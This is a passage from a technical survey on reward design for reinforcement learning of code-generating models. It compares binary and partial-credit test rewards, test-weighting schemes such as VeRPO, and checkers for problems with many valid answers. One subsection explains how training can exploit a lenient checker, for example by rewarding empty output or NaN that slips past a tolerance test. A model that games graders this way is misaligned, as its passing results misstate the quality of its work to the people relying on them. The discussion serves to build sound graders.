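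These experiments did not involve code, and test results contain much less random noise than a model's ratings of essays. The error in a pass rate is mostly systematic, so larger groups or repeated tests would not average it away. Running the brute-force matrix program again would give roughly the same 84%, which would be just as misleading about how close the program is to a correct one.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation cannot fully explain the weak results of partial credit. *Magistral* describes a system that omits this division, and its pass-rate model still did slightly worse. Xu and colleagues used RLOO, which also omits it, in the repair experiment where training on the plain pass rate collapsed. There, 58.3% of the positive advantages went to code changes that left the pass rate unchanged, because the reward punished breaking something much more than it rewarded progress.

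### One step, one reference

The single-update test also has limits. Deng, Ren and colleagues ran a similar test on mathematics problems in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), using a binary reward and groups of eight answers. They measured whether one GRPO update made the model's own correct answers more likely. For some problems, those answers became only slightly more likely, or even less likely. This happened mostly when answers marked wrong were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. Penalising such an answer also penalises the correct reasoning it shares with the successful ones.

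Binary rewards can therefore also push a model away from correct solutions. In the largest-sum example, they do this by penalising program B, whose only mistake is in one line. If A is in the group, its positive advantage may offset this, but part of the update still works against A.

Deng and colleagues then removed the penalties by setting every negative advantage to zero. A single update now increased the likelihood of the correct answers by much more, in many cases several times as much. But when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, its average score was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO. Because the larger gain after one step came with a worse final model, a near-zero result after one step does not rule out a benefit over hundreds of steps. In Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment, a pass-rate warm-up did lead to the first full-pass programs on one family of problems.

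The comparison with an added correct program is also biased towards Li and colleagues' conclusion. They added a rewritten version of the reference program so that the update would not include the exact text they measured. But an update towards a rewritten version will almost certainly make the original more likely too. A harder test would add a correct program that uses a different method, or one that the model itself wrote on a lucky attempt.

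Measuring closeness to a single reference can also miss progress towards other correct solutions. The largest-sum problem has several good solutions. One goes through the list once, as program A does. Another splits the list in half, solves each half, and then checks the stretches that cross the middle. Suppose the reference uses the first method and a rollout uses the second, with one wrong index. The rollout is one character away from correct, but the judge's instructions favour the label "different core algorithm" when the main approach differs, and a rollout with that label counts as unpromising. Training the model towards this rollout might also do little to raise the reference's probability. The study may therefore have missed some progress, especially on problems with many possible methods. Using several references per problem, each with a different method, would show how much this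 matters.

### False signals in Mistral's run

The reversals that Li and colleagues counted are examples of the false signals that Mistral's researchers had suspected a year earlier, though the two groups studied different models and problems.

Time limits illustrate their other suspicion, that partial rewards are sensitive to minor differences between implementations. Mistral allowed four seconds per test. Suppose two programs use the same method, which is too slow for the largest inputs, but one has a slightly more efficient loop. It might finish 17 of the 20 tests in time while the other finishes 15. The more efficient program would then earn a higher pass-rate reward, although neither is closer to a method fast enough for the largest inputs. Both would earn the same binary reward.

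Mistral's researchers thought that both effects could make training batches less meaningful. Partial credit also changes which groups a batch contains, regardless of how the algorithm scales advantages. Under the binary reward, every group that Mistral's trainer kept had at least one program that passed all the tests. With the pass rate as the reward, the trainer would also keep groups in which every program is wrong. If it discarded 60% of groups under the binary reward and 20% under the pass rate, as assumed earlier, these all-wrong groups would make up half of each batch. After the same number of steps, the model would have trained on half as many groups containing a correct program.

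## Can weighting the tests make partial credit work?

The brute-force matrix program earned 84% of the pass-rate reward because only a small share of the tests required a faster one. If those tests counted for more, the program would earn less. Some researchers have therefore kept partial credit but changed how much each test is worth.

Wang and colleagues write such rewards as a weighted sum:

$$R_w(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,s_k(y)$$

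$s_k(y)$ is again the result of test $k$ (1 or 0), and the weight $w_k$ is the credit for passing it. Setting every weight to $1/K$ gives the pass rate. No choice of weights reproduces the binary reward on a suite of two or more tests, because a program earns credit for passing any test with a positive weight, even if it fails all the others.

### When most tests are easy

Suppose the suite for the largest-sum problem has 90 short lists and 10 very long ones, and the group has ten programs. Nine are slow, like program C, and get every short list right but run out of time on the long ones. The tenth, program E, uses the fast method but ignores the last number in the list. It gets all ten long lists right, because their largest sums don't depend on the last number, but gets 60 of the short ones wrong. Changing one character would make E correct, while the slow programs need a different method.

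The slow programs each have a pass rate of 0.90, and E has a pass rate of 0.40. The group's mean is 0.85, of which the short lists contribute 0.84. Before any rescaling, E's advantage is -0.45 and each slow program's is 0.05, so training makes E, the only fast program, less likely. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, E's advantage becomes -3.

To see where the penalty comes from, let $\rho_k$ be the share of programs in the group that pass test $k$. Subtracting the group's mean from the reward of program $y_i$ gives

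$$A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,(s_k(y_i)-\rho_k)$$

A test that every program passes has no effect on the update, whatever its weight, so the 30 short lists that E gets right make no difference to it. The problem comes from the remaining 60 tests, which the other nine programs pass. E fails all 60 because of one mistake, so the reward counts that mistake 60 times.

Wang and colleagues call this effect cardinality bias. They point out that the group's mean reward equals $\sum_k w_k\rho_k$, so many easy tests can contribute most of it even if each has a small weight. A program then scores above the mean mainly by passing more easy tests than the other programs in the group, and progress on hard tests has little effect.

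They measured how common such suites are by testing Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of about 25,000 programming problems, before training the model. They called a test easy if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. For 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were easy. In two other collections, the shares were 58% and 57%. During training, many tests of medium difficulty became easy too.

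These figures include problems that the model had nearly mastered. If a model solves a problem in 85% of its attempts, each test has a pass rate of at least 85%, so all the tests count as easy and weighting them makes little difference. The 53% therefore does not measure how often a large block of easy tests outweighs a few hard ones on problems the model usually fails, where the bias would do the most harm.

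### Points for levels of difficulty

Xiaomi tried to correct the balance when it trained MiMo-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. *MiMo* (2025) describes a reward based on the scoring rules of the IOI. Several models first write multiple solutions to each problem. The share of solutions that pass a test determines the test's difficulty, and a clustering step sorts the tests into levels. Each level is worth a certain number of points, which a program can earn in one of two ways:

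- Under the strict scheme, a program earns the points for a level only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier levels.
- Under the soft scheme, each level's points are divided equally among its tests, and the program earns the share for every test it passes.

The two schemes can rank the same programs in opposite orders. Suppose the 90 short lists form an easy level and the 10 long lists form a hard one, with each level worth 50 points. The slow programs earn 50 points under either scheme. Under the soft scheme, Program E earns about 17 points for a third of the short lists and 50 for the long ones, or about 67 in total. Under the strict scheme it earns nothing, because a program that fails on short lists gets no points for the long ones either.

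The soft scheme is a weighted sum in which each test's weight is its level's points divided by the number of tests in that level, so adding easy tests doesn't make the easy level worth more. The strict scheme is closer to the binary reward. If there were only one level, the strict scheme would be the binary reward and the soft scheme would be the pass rate.

Neither scheme fully reproduces IOI scoring. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) notes that each of the six problems in the 2025 contest had between 2 and 12 subtasks. People design these subtasks, often making each one a complete, easier version of the problem. A level based on measured pass rates could instead group tests on long lists with tests of an unrelated special case, because models fail both equally often. Passing that level would not mean solving any particular version of the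 problem.

Xiaomi compared both schemes with a baseline that did not use test difficulty. It shows the results in a graph and gives no scores in the text, so the experiment is weak evidence for either scheme. Reinforcement learning raised the finished model's score on version 5 of LiveCodeBench from 52.3% to 57.8%, but the training also included 100,000 mathematics problems, dynamic sampling and other changes, so the gain does not show whether either scheme helped.

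### A controlled test of difficulty weights

In their comparison of binary and pass-rate rewards, Li and colleagues tested a reward inspired by Xiaomi's. They had three models of different strength write solutions to each problem and averaged the pass rates for each test, giving stronger models more influence. Within each problem, they labeled roughly the third of tests with the lowest pass rates "hard", the next third "medium" and the rest "easy", and gave harder tests larger weights. If the models nearly always passed every test for a problem, or nearly always failed every one, all its tests got the same label.

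| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Pass rate | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Pass rate with difficulty weights | 40.4% | 55.3% |

Weighting the tests gave no improvement over the binary reward and scored slightly below the plain pass rate. All three rows come from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, trained with GRPO.

This is evidence against one way of choosing the weights, and that method may have been weak because it ranks the tests. Suppose 90 of 100 tests have pass rates between 0.90 and 0.99 and the other 10 have a pass rate of 0.10. The lowest third then contains the 10 hard tests and about 23 that the models almost always pass, and all of them get the same large weight. Li and colleagues also say their reward only approximates Xiaomi's, because key details of the original are not public.

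The weights were also fixed before training. A test that was hard for the starting model may be easy a few hundred steps later, but it keeps its large weight. Separate weights for each training step would avoid this.

### Weights that follow the model

VeRPO, the method that Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, recalculates the weights for every rollout group. After running all the programs on all the tests, the trainer computes $\rho_k$, the share that pass test $k$. It then estimates how many tests in the suite have a similar pass rate:

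$$\hat N_k=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(-\frac{(\rho_k-\rho_j)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

A test with the same pass rate as test $k$ adds 1 to this count, and a test with a very different pass rate adds almost nothing. The bandwidth $h$ determines how close two pass rates must be to count as similar. In the paper's worked examples, $h$ is half the standard deviation of the pass rates in the suite.

The weight of the test combines this count with its difficulty:

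$$w_k=\frac{\exp(-\alpha\rho_k)}{\hat N_k+\delta}$$

The numerator is larger for tests that fewer programs pass. Dividing by $\hat N_k$ corrects for the number of similar tests, much as the soft scheme divides a level's points among its tests. The tiny constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero.

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2. The numerator is then 1 for a test that no program passes and about 0.135 for one that every program passes, a ratio of 7.4 to 1. Difficulty alone therefore can't make the hard tests outweigh the easy ones when there are more than 7.4 times as many easy tests. The largest-sum example has nine short lists for every long one, so the short lists still outweigh the long ones.

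Here are the weights for that example, leaving out $\delta$:

| Tests | Number | Share of programs that pass | $\exp(-2\rho_k)$ | $\hat N_k$ | Weight per test | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lists that E gets right | 30 | 1.0 | 0.135 | 74.0 | 0.0018 | 0.055 |
| Short lists that E gets wrong | 60 | 0.9 | 0.165 | 82.0 | 0.0020 | 0.121 |
| Long lists | 10 | 0.1 | 0.819 | 10.0 | 0.0819 | 0.819 |

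The two kinds of short list have such similar pass rates that each adds to the other's count. With equal weights, the long lists accounted for 10% of the available credit. They now account for 82%, and this changes which programs training makes more likely:

| Weights | Reward, slow program | Reward, E | Advantage, slow program | Advantage, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 | -0.45 |
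| Difficulty only | 13.98 | 12.25 | 0.17 | -1.56 |
| Difficulty and number of similar tests | 0.18 | 0.87 | -0.07 | 0.63 |

The scales differ because the weights do not add up to 1, but the signs are comparable. With difficulty weights alone, the update still makes E less likely. With the correction for similar tests, it makes E more likely and the slow programs less likely.

### Adding the binary reward

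VeRPO computes one advantage from the weighted sum and another from a binary reward, then adds them. The binary reward is 1 for a program that passes every test, multiplied by 0.95 for each attempt used. When the model can revise its program after seeing the test results, this discount favours reaching a correct program in fewer attempts.

Suppose a fully correct program replaces one of the nine slow ones. Two of the ten programs now pass the long lists, and the weights change slightly. Ignoring the discount, the advantages are:

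| Program | From the weighted tests | From the binary reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| E | 0.42 | -0.10 | 0.32 |
| Each slow program | -0.12 | -0.10 | -0.22 |

The weighted tests alone would reinforce E almost as strongly as the correct program. Adding the binary reward makes the correct program's advantage about four and a half times E's. When no program in the group is correct, the binary part is 0 for all of them, so the weighted tests determine the update.

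Calculating all this added 0.10 seconds to each training step, less than 0.02% of the total, and required no extra graphics memory.

### Results

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on TACO problems and tested it on six benchmarks. When the model had one attempt per problem in both training and testing, VeRPO's average pass@1 was 1.26 points higher than with a binary reward. When it had up to four attempts, VeRPO's average was 3.12 points higher. The largest gain was on a set of problems from the contest site Codeforces, where pass@1 rose 8.83 points, from 31.61% to 40.44%.

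The single-attempt result is the cleaner test of partial credit because, with one attempt, the discount multiplies the reward of every correct program by the same 0.95 and so cannot favour one over another. The single-attempt setting is also closer to the one in which Li and colleagues found no gain from difficulty weights. The lead of 1.26 points is small enough that chance could explain much of it, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

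VeRPO was also ahead on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, by 3.53 points on average. This supports the overall result, but the gains were spread differently across the benchmarks. The lead on Codeforces was only 2.86 points, and the largest gain, 6.29 points, was on LiveCodeBench, where the larger model had gained 2.57 points with several attempts. The 8.83 figure is therefore a poor guide to what another team should expect.

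The learning curves also suggest a smaller gap, of about 6 points. During training, the binary run peaked at about 34% on Codeforces and the VeRPO run at about 40%. The two runs were level for the first 50 steps, and VeRPO pulled ahead from about step 80. In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the plain pass rate led early and then lost its lead. If the late gain is real, VeRPO does more than speed up early training.

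### How much comes from the weights?

VeRPO differs from a plain binary reward in several ways, and Wang and colleagues trained versions with different parts removed. Each version could make up to four attempts per problem. The last two columns of the table below show pass@1 averaged over five benchmarks: Codeforces, LiveCodeBench, the extended version of HumanEval (short Python tasks), and the full and hard versions of BigCodeBench, whose tasks require calls to many software libraries.

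| Credit for individual tests | Codeforces, without VeRPO's binary reward | Codeforces, with it | Average, without it | Average, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.61 (ordinary binary reward) | 34.68 | 51.5 (ordinary binary reward) | 52.5 |
| Pass rate | 29.41 | 35.75 | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Difficulty weights only | 35.23 | 35.11 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Full weights | 37.62 | 40.44 | 53.7 | 55.0 |

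The first row shows that part of the gain may not come from partial credit. Both Codeforces scores in that row come from binary rewards, yet VeRPO's version scored 3.07 points higher. Its discount for extra attempts is the most obvious difference. Adding the plain pass rate to that version raised the score by 1.07 points, and replacing equal weights with the full weights raised it by another 4.69. By this count, the weights account for slightly more than half of the 8.83-point gain.

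How much each part contributes depends on which is added first. Adding the full weights to the plain pass rate gains 8.21 points, but only 4.69 if the binary reward is already there. Adding the binary reward to the plain pass rate gains 6.34 points, but only 2.82 if the full weights are already there. Averaged over the two orders, the weights add 6.45 points and the binary reward adds 4.58, so both matter, and each partly makes up for the absence of the other.

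On LiveCodeBench, the weights made less difference. The ordinary binary reward scored 30.50, VeRPO's binary reward 30.64, a binary reward combined with the plain pass rate 32.00, and the full method 33.07. Adding the pass rate raised the score more than changing the weights did. A team that already computes pass rates could try this simpler combination first.

The results for difficulty weights are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues write that these weights, used alone, do worse than the ordinary binary reward. They do on LiveCodeBench and both versions of BigCodeBench, but on Codeforces they score 3.62 points higher. Adding the binary reward lowers that Codeforces score slightly, although it helps with both of the other kinds of weights. Variation between single runs may explain this. If so, differences of a point or two elsewhere in the table are not reliable either.

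On average, difficulty weights alone performed about the same as the ordinary binary reward (51.7 against 51.5), which agrees with Li and colleagues' result. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because neither found a clear overall benefit from giving hard tests more weight without correcting for the number of easy ones. Li and colleagues did not test that correction or a binary reward used alongside the weights.

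Independent evidence is limited. Xu and colleagues adapted VeRPO's weights to agents that repair whole projects, and the weighted reward performed about as well as a binary reward on one benchmark and better on another.

### What test results cannot distinguish

Program E deserved its large reward because it was one character away from correct. But training uses only the record of which tests each program passes, and a much worse program can have the same record. If the ten long lists contain no negative numbers and end in a zero, Program D, which adds up the whole list, passes all of them, as does E, because leaving out the last number does no harm. If the 30 short lists that E gets right also fit this description, and the other 60 all begin with a negative number, D passes exactly the tests that E passes. In E's place, D would get the same advantage of 0.63 from VeRPO, whereas the plain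 pass rate would have made D less likely.

Large weights on rarely passed tests therefore help only if those tests are hard because they require a correct approach. A long list with no negative numbers is hard for slow programs, but it does not check whether a fast program's approach is correct. A test may also be rarely passed because its stored answer is wrong, and a program that happens to produce the same wrong answer would earn a large reward.

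An example from Wang and colleagues raises the same doubt. One program passes 90 of 100 easy tests and none of 10 hard ones, while another passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. Difficulty weights alone favour the first program, which earns 13.5 against 10.85 for the second. The full weights reverse the ranking, giving the second program 0.41 and the first 0.135. Wang and colleagues treat this reversal as a correction, but the second program fails half of the easy tests, and its results don't show that it is easier to repair.

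Weights based on pass rates also leave some ties. Among the original four programs, B failed the two lists with only negative numbers and C failed the two longest lists. If these are four different lists and D fails them all, two of the four programs pass each list. All four tests then have the same pass rate and therefore the same weight, so B and C still earn equal rewards. The correction for similar tests treats all four as the same kind, because it compares only how many programs pass each test, not which ones.

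Weights also can't help with a test that no program in the group passes. If all ten programs are slow, the long-list tests get the largest possible weights but contribute nothing to any advantage, so the update depends entirely on differences in the easier tests. If the model passes a test 10% of the time, no program will pass it in about 35% of groups of ten, since $0.9^{10}$ is about 0.35. Getting one program to pass a hard test is still a much lower barrier than the binary reward's, which requires one program to pass every test.

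### Keeping a full pass dominant

Another way to limit the harm from partial credit is to make it small. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* gives a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, -0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of the pass rate for anything in between. All tests count equally, and a program that passes 99% of them earns only 0.099. If the group contains a correct program, the difference between correct and incorrect programs dominates the update.

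Making partial credit small doesn't help when every program in a group fails. That paper trains with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every program passes some tests but not all, this division cancels the factor of a tenth, so the slow programs in the example would still gain and E would still lose. VeRPO leaves out the division, and restoring it lowered the Codeforces score from 40.44 to 38.05.

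Xiaomi has since moved its finer distinctions from failing programs to passing ones, at least for agents that work on whole projects. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, trained its MiMo-V2.5 model on 5,545 such tasks with a plain binary reward. For the next version, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a reward for some of the easier tasks that multiplies the binary test result by two scores from a grading model:

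$$R=R_{\text{test}}\cdot S_{\text{solution}}\cdot S_{\text{behaviour}}$$

The first score rates the quality of the code and the second how the agent went about the work. Any failed test makes the product 0, so all incorrect programs earn the same reward. If every program in the group passes, the quality scores can still provide a signal, which neither the pass rate nor any weighting of the tests can do. But the reward provides no signal when every program fails, the case that Xiaomi's difficulty levels were meant to address in 2025. The grading also takes far more computation than reweighting test results. For the largest MiMo-V2.6 model, grading across all task types accounted for 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning.

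## How are outputs judged when a problem has many correct answers?

Every reward based on tests depends on judging each output correctly. A test has an input and usually a stored answer, which the makers of the suite produce by running a reference solution. In the largest-sum problem, each list has only one right answer, so the grader can compare the program's output with the stored answer. Other problems have many right answers for the same input, so a plain comparison rejects correct programs whose output differs from the stored answer.

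### Comparing an output with a stored answer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, a collection of 11,690 contest problems with generated tests, provide ready-made rules for problems with one answer:

| Rule | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| Full text | The same characters, including spaces and line breaks |
| Tokens | The same words and numbers in the same order, with any spacing |
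| Yes/no | The same sequence of yes and no, in capitals or small letters |
| Numeric tolerance | The same sequence of numbers, each within a permitted error |

Under the full-text rule, an extra space at the end of a line makes a correct answer wrong. The token rule ignores such differences, but it still treats 0.5 and 0.50 as different. For decimal answers, the grader therefore needs a tolerance. If the program prints $a$ and the stored answer is $b$, the number passes when

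$$|a-b|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{|a-b|}{|b|}\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is typically $10^{-4}$, $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-9}$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, a program can print 0.333333 for one third. It can also print 2,000,001 for 2,000,000, because the relative error is only half a millionth.

When several answers are correct, the grader needs a checker, a program written for that problem. The checker receives the test input, the submitted program's output and often the stored answer, and tests whether the output is valid.

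### A checker for "print any valid ordering"

Suppose the input lists $n$ tasks, numbered from 1 to $n$, and rules such as "task 3 comes before task 1". The program must print all the tasks in any order that obeys the rules. There can be up to $n!$ valid orders, which for 20 tasks is about 2.4 quintillion, so nobody can store them all. Checking a single order is easy:

1. Read the number of tasks and the rules from the test input.
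2. Reject the output if it contains anything other than whole numbers from 1 to $n$.
3. Reject it if it does not contain exactly $n$ numbers.
4. Reject it if any number appears twice. Together with the previous steps, this ensures that no task is missing.
5. Note the position of each task, and reject the output if any rule's earlier task comes after its later one.
6. Accept everything else.

This checker does not need the stored answer, but others do. If the rules can contradict each other and the program must then print -1, the checker needs the stored answer to determine whether a valid order exists. If the problem asks for any shortest route through a network, the checker can follow the route to confirm that it exists, but it needs the stored answer to check that no route is shorter.

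*Solvita* (2026) avoids stored answers by prompting a language model to write checkers that either test the output's properties or compute the answer with a slow but simple method. This prevents errors caused by wrong stored answers, but the slow method is practical only on small inputs.

*ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a system for running and grading programs, first compares the output with the stored answer and runs the checker only if the two differ. This saves computing time and prevents an overly strict checker from rejecting an output that matches the stored answer.

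### Why partial credit does not replace a checker

Suppose the ordering problem has ten tests, only three of which have a single valid order. The reference solution always picks the lowest-numbered task that the rules allow next. A rollout group contains three programs:

- Program F always picks the highest-numbered task that the rules allow next. It is correct.
- Program G picks the lowest-numbered task but ignores the last rule in the input. It prints an invalid order in four tests.
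- Program H prints the tasks in numerical order and ignores the rules. This is a valid order in only two tests.

When outputs are compared with the stored answer, F passes three tests, the ones with only one correct answer. A checker does not change which tests G and H pass, because their valid outputs happen to match the reference solution's.

| Program | Pass rate, comparison | GRPO advantage | Pass rate, checker | GRPO advantage |
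|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (correct) | 0.3 | -0.39 | 1.0 | 1.22 |
| G (wrong) | 0.6 | 1.37 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| H (wrong) | 0.2 | -0.98 | 0.2 | -1.22 |

Without a checker, the pass-rate reward makes the correct program less likely and strongly reinforces G. The binary reward does less harm in this group because it gives all three programs 0, which leaves no training signal.

The binary reward also penalises F if the group contains a correct program that follows the reference solution's convention. Adding such a program as a fourth member gives F a GRPO advantage of -0.58 under the binary reward and -0.72 under the pass rate. Both rewards then train the model to follow an arbitrary convention that the problem statement doesn't specify.

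Partial credit reduces the error when only a few tests have several valid answers. If nine of the ten tests had a single valid order, F would get 0.9 under the pass rate and still 0 under the binary reward. But F's pass rate would still be lower than that of any program that passes all ten tests by following the reference's convention, and the same as that of a wrong program that fails one test.

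### How common are these problems?

Estimates for contest problems range from about 15% to 30%, depending on the collection and on how the researchers identify them:

- *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark of Codeforces problems, found that 30 of 100 randomly chosen problems needed a checker. With a sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 40%.
- *CodeContests+* estimates that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several valid answers.
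- He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, found that 25.4% of the problems in their collection, HardTests, needed more than a text comparison. The collection has 26,600 problems from 13 contest sites.
- Zheng and colleagues had a language model classify 34,757 Python problems from their descriptions. It marked 14.57% as needing a checker, about four-fifths of them because they have several valid outputs and the rest because they need a numeric tolerance.

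The last study also found that exact comparison rejected 59% of the correct reference solutions to the problems that needed a checker. If each problem has one reference solution, that is about 9% of the problems in the whole collection. Some of these rejections could have other causes, such as wrong stored answers.

Older collections mostly made no allowance for multiple correct answers. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) compared the outputs of correct human solutions and found that about a quarter of its validation problems had several right answers. It still judged programs against a single output, the one that most human solutions printed. CodeContests, the training collection released with that work, has no checkers. *CodeContests+* examined 10,166 CodeContests problems and found that the tests for over 4,000 of them rejected at least 90% of correct programs. The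 two main causes were the missing checkers and invalid test inputs.

### Avoiding the need for a checker

One way to get reliable verdicts is to submit programs to the site that set the problem. *CodeElo* submits them to Codeforces, whose own checkers judge them. This works for a benchmark with a few hundred problems, but each of Li and colleagues' training runs produced about 786,000 programs. Because online judges take far too long, He and colleagues rule them out as a source of training rewards, though they use the judges' verdicts to evaluate tests. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) also object that automated testing on public judges slows the service for human contestants.

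A simpler option is to leave these problems out. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) builds a benchmark of 500 problems and excludes every problem that needs a checker. Doing the same for training would remove a quarter or more of the Codeforces problems. The removed problems would not be a random sample, since many ask the program to construct something, such as a route or an arrangement, and the model would get less practice at that.

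In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) write checkers and also filter individual tests. They run two reference solutions on each generated input and discard the input if the outputs differ. In the ordering problem, the result depends on which two solutions they use. If one solution picks the lowest-numbered task and the other the highest, only the three tests with a single valid order remain, and F passes them all. If both pick the lowest, all ten tests remain and F still fails seven.

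Comparing solutions to find which problems need a checker has the same weakness. *When Elo Lies* (2026) runs three accepted solutions per problem and looks for differences in their outputs. If 80% of programmers use one convention and the rest use another, three randomly chosen solutions would agree 52% of the time ($0.8^3+0.2^3$) on a test where the conventions give different outputs. Comparing more solutions would help, as would reading the problem statement, which usually specifies whether any valid answer is accepted.

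### How accurate are generated checkers?

Writing thousands of checkers by hand would take too long, so recent collections have language models write them. Zheng and colleagues tested such checkers on 27 difficult problems for which people had written reliable ones. The test used 269 correct and 260 incorrect programs:

| Model that wrote the checkers | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
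|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 84.2% |

These rates are much better than those of exact comparison, but they can still be too high for training on hard problems. If one of 16 rollouts is correct and the checker accepts 13.5% of incorrect programs, it will accept about two wrong programs on average, twice the number of correct ones. The share of wrong programs accepted is probably lower across a whole collection, because these 27 problems were chosen for being hard to check and many of a model's failures are crashes or timeouts, which no checker has to judge. The errors are also likely to be concentrated in a few bad checkers.

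Fu and colleagues had a model write checkers for 700 problems and counted a checker as valid if it gave the right result in more than 95 of 100 test cases. At first, 334 checkers (48%) were valid. After the model reviewed and corrected its own work, 426 (61%) were valid. The corrections mostly made the validity checks stricter and the numeric tolerances more sensible.

*CodeContests+*, by contrast, reports that its faulty checkers more often reject correct answers than accept wrong ones. This may be because it tests each checker by using the sample output from the problem statement as both the program's output and the stored answer. A checker that merely compares the two texts passes this test, even though it would reject every other valid answer. A better test would include a valid output that differs from the stored one.

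Shi and colleagues use a language model to test each checker with wrong outputs that look plausible and correct outputs that a rigid checker might reject. If the checker misjudges an output, the model repairs the checker. Because the model could also be wrong about which outputs are correct, it uses only very small inputs and explains its answer step by step, and a second model reviews the result.

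On 1,000 problems that need a checker, these repairs raised the share of correct programs accepted from 95.5% to 96.6% and the share of incorrect programs rejected from 82.1% to 84.0%. They removed a quarter of the false rejections but only a ninth of the false acceptances, most of which came from weak test inputs. Human experts still had to write or correct the tools in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for very hard problems, where judging an output can itself be a difficult algorithmic problem.

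In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) have a model write three checkers and keep the one that does best on 40 test cases. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, the full system wrongly rejected 1.2% of correct programs. Without the selection step, it wrongly rejected at most 1.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The same model writes the checkers and the 40 cases, so if it misreads the problem, both may contain the same mistake. *CodeContests-O* (2026) revises the checker and the test inputs together, so the checker can handle new edge cases as they appear.

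Some mistakes are hard to find without an expert. *InteractBench* (2026) covers problems in which the program sends queries about hidden data to a judging program, called an interactor, which replies and decides the result. In one problem, the program has to identify a hidden list of numbers from 1 to 4, or print -1 if more than one list fits the replies. The interactor treated a long enough list as identifiable if any three of its numbers could be the sides of a triangle. Some such lists are not identifiable, so the interactor wrongly rejected -1 for them. An expert replaced this rule with a search for a second list that fits the same replies, then confirmed the new rule on every possible list of up to nine numbers.

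### How training can exploit a lenient checker

An overly strict checker withholds reward from correct programs, while an overly lenient one rewards wrong programs, and training then makes those wrong programs more common.

Suppose the ordering checker omits steps 3 and 4 and tests a rule only if both of its tasks appear in the output. A program that prints nothing then breaks no rules and passes every test, so its binary and pass-rate rewards are both 1. If it is the only program in its group to pass, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would a correct program in its place. Printing nothing is much easier than solving the problem, so it could soon become the model's usual answer.

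Numeric checkers can fail in a similar way. Many languages use the value NaN ("not a number") for undefined results such as zero divided by zero, and any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number comes out false. A checker that rejects an answer if the error is greater than $10^{-6}$ will therefore accept NaN, while one that accepts an answer only if the error is at most $10^{-6}$ will reject it, even though the two rules are equivalent for ordinary numbers.

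Zheng and colleagues have a model write their checkers, and the example they give it includes a test for empty output. Before deploying a checker, they confirm that it accepts known correct solutions and rejects empty or known incorrect outputs. These steps would catch the program that prints nothing, but not necessarily one that prints a single task.

### The effect on training

Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with and without generated checkers, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. They used a collection of 26,000 problems, 2,800 of which needed a checker, and a subset of 1,200 whose reference solutions failed exact comparison but passed the generated checker. The scores are pass@1 on two versions of LiveCodeBench:

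| Training problems | Judging | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 25.09% | 27.21% |
| 1,200 selected | Exact comparison | 27.24% | 27.94% |
| 1,200 selected | With checkers | 33.15% | 32.35% |
| All 26,000 | Exact comparison | 37.19% | 34.12% |
| All 26,000 | With checkers | 38.17% | 36.03% |

The researchers chose the small subset because exact comparison works worst on those problems, so the gains of 5.9 and 4.4 points there show how much checkers can help in the worst case. On the full collection, the gains were 1.0 and 1.9 points, or about three problems on each benchmark. The researchers report no repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. A small gain is also expected, since only about 11% of the problems need a checker.

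LiveCodeBench may understate the benefit because it has no custom checkers, so it cannot fairly judge solutions to problems with many valid answers. The training experiments in *CodeContests+* and by He and colleagues also found gains, but they replaced both the test inputs and the checkers, so they cannot separate the two effects. Zheng and colleagues did not compare binary and pass-rate rewards with and without checkers, which would show directly whether partial credit makes a missing checker more or less harmful.

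### Checkers that return a score

In some olympiad tasks, some valid answers are better than others. A task might ask for the most valuable set of objects that fits into a bag, and award points according to how close the set's total value comes to the best known total. The checker first confirms that the objects exist and fit into the bag, and gives an invalid answer 0. It scores a valid answer with a fraction instead of a pass or a fail.

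The average of these fractions can replace the pass rate, but it measures something different. Suppose one program reaches 90% of the best value on each of ten tests, while another finds the best answer on nine and prints an invalid one on the tenth. Both average 0.9, although the first program always gives a usable answer and the second may have a serious bug.

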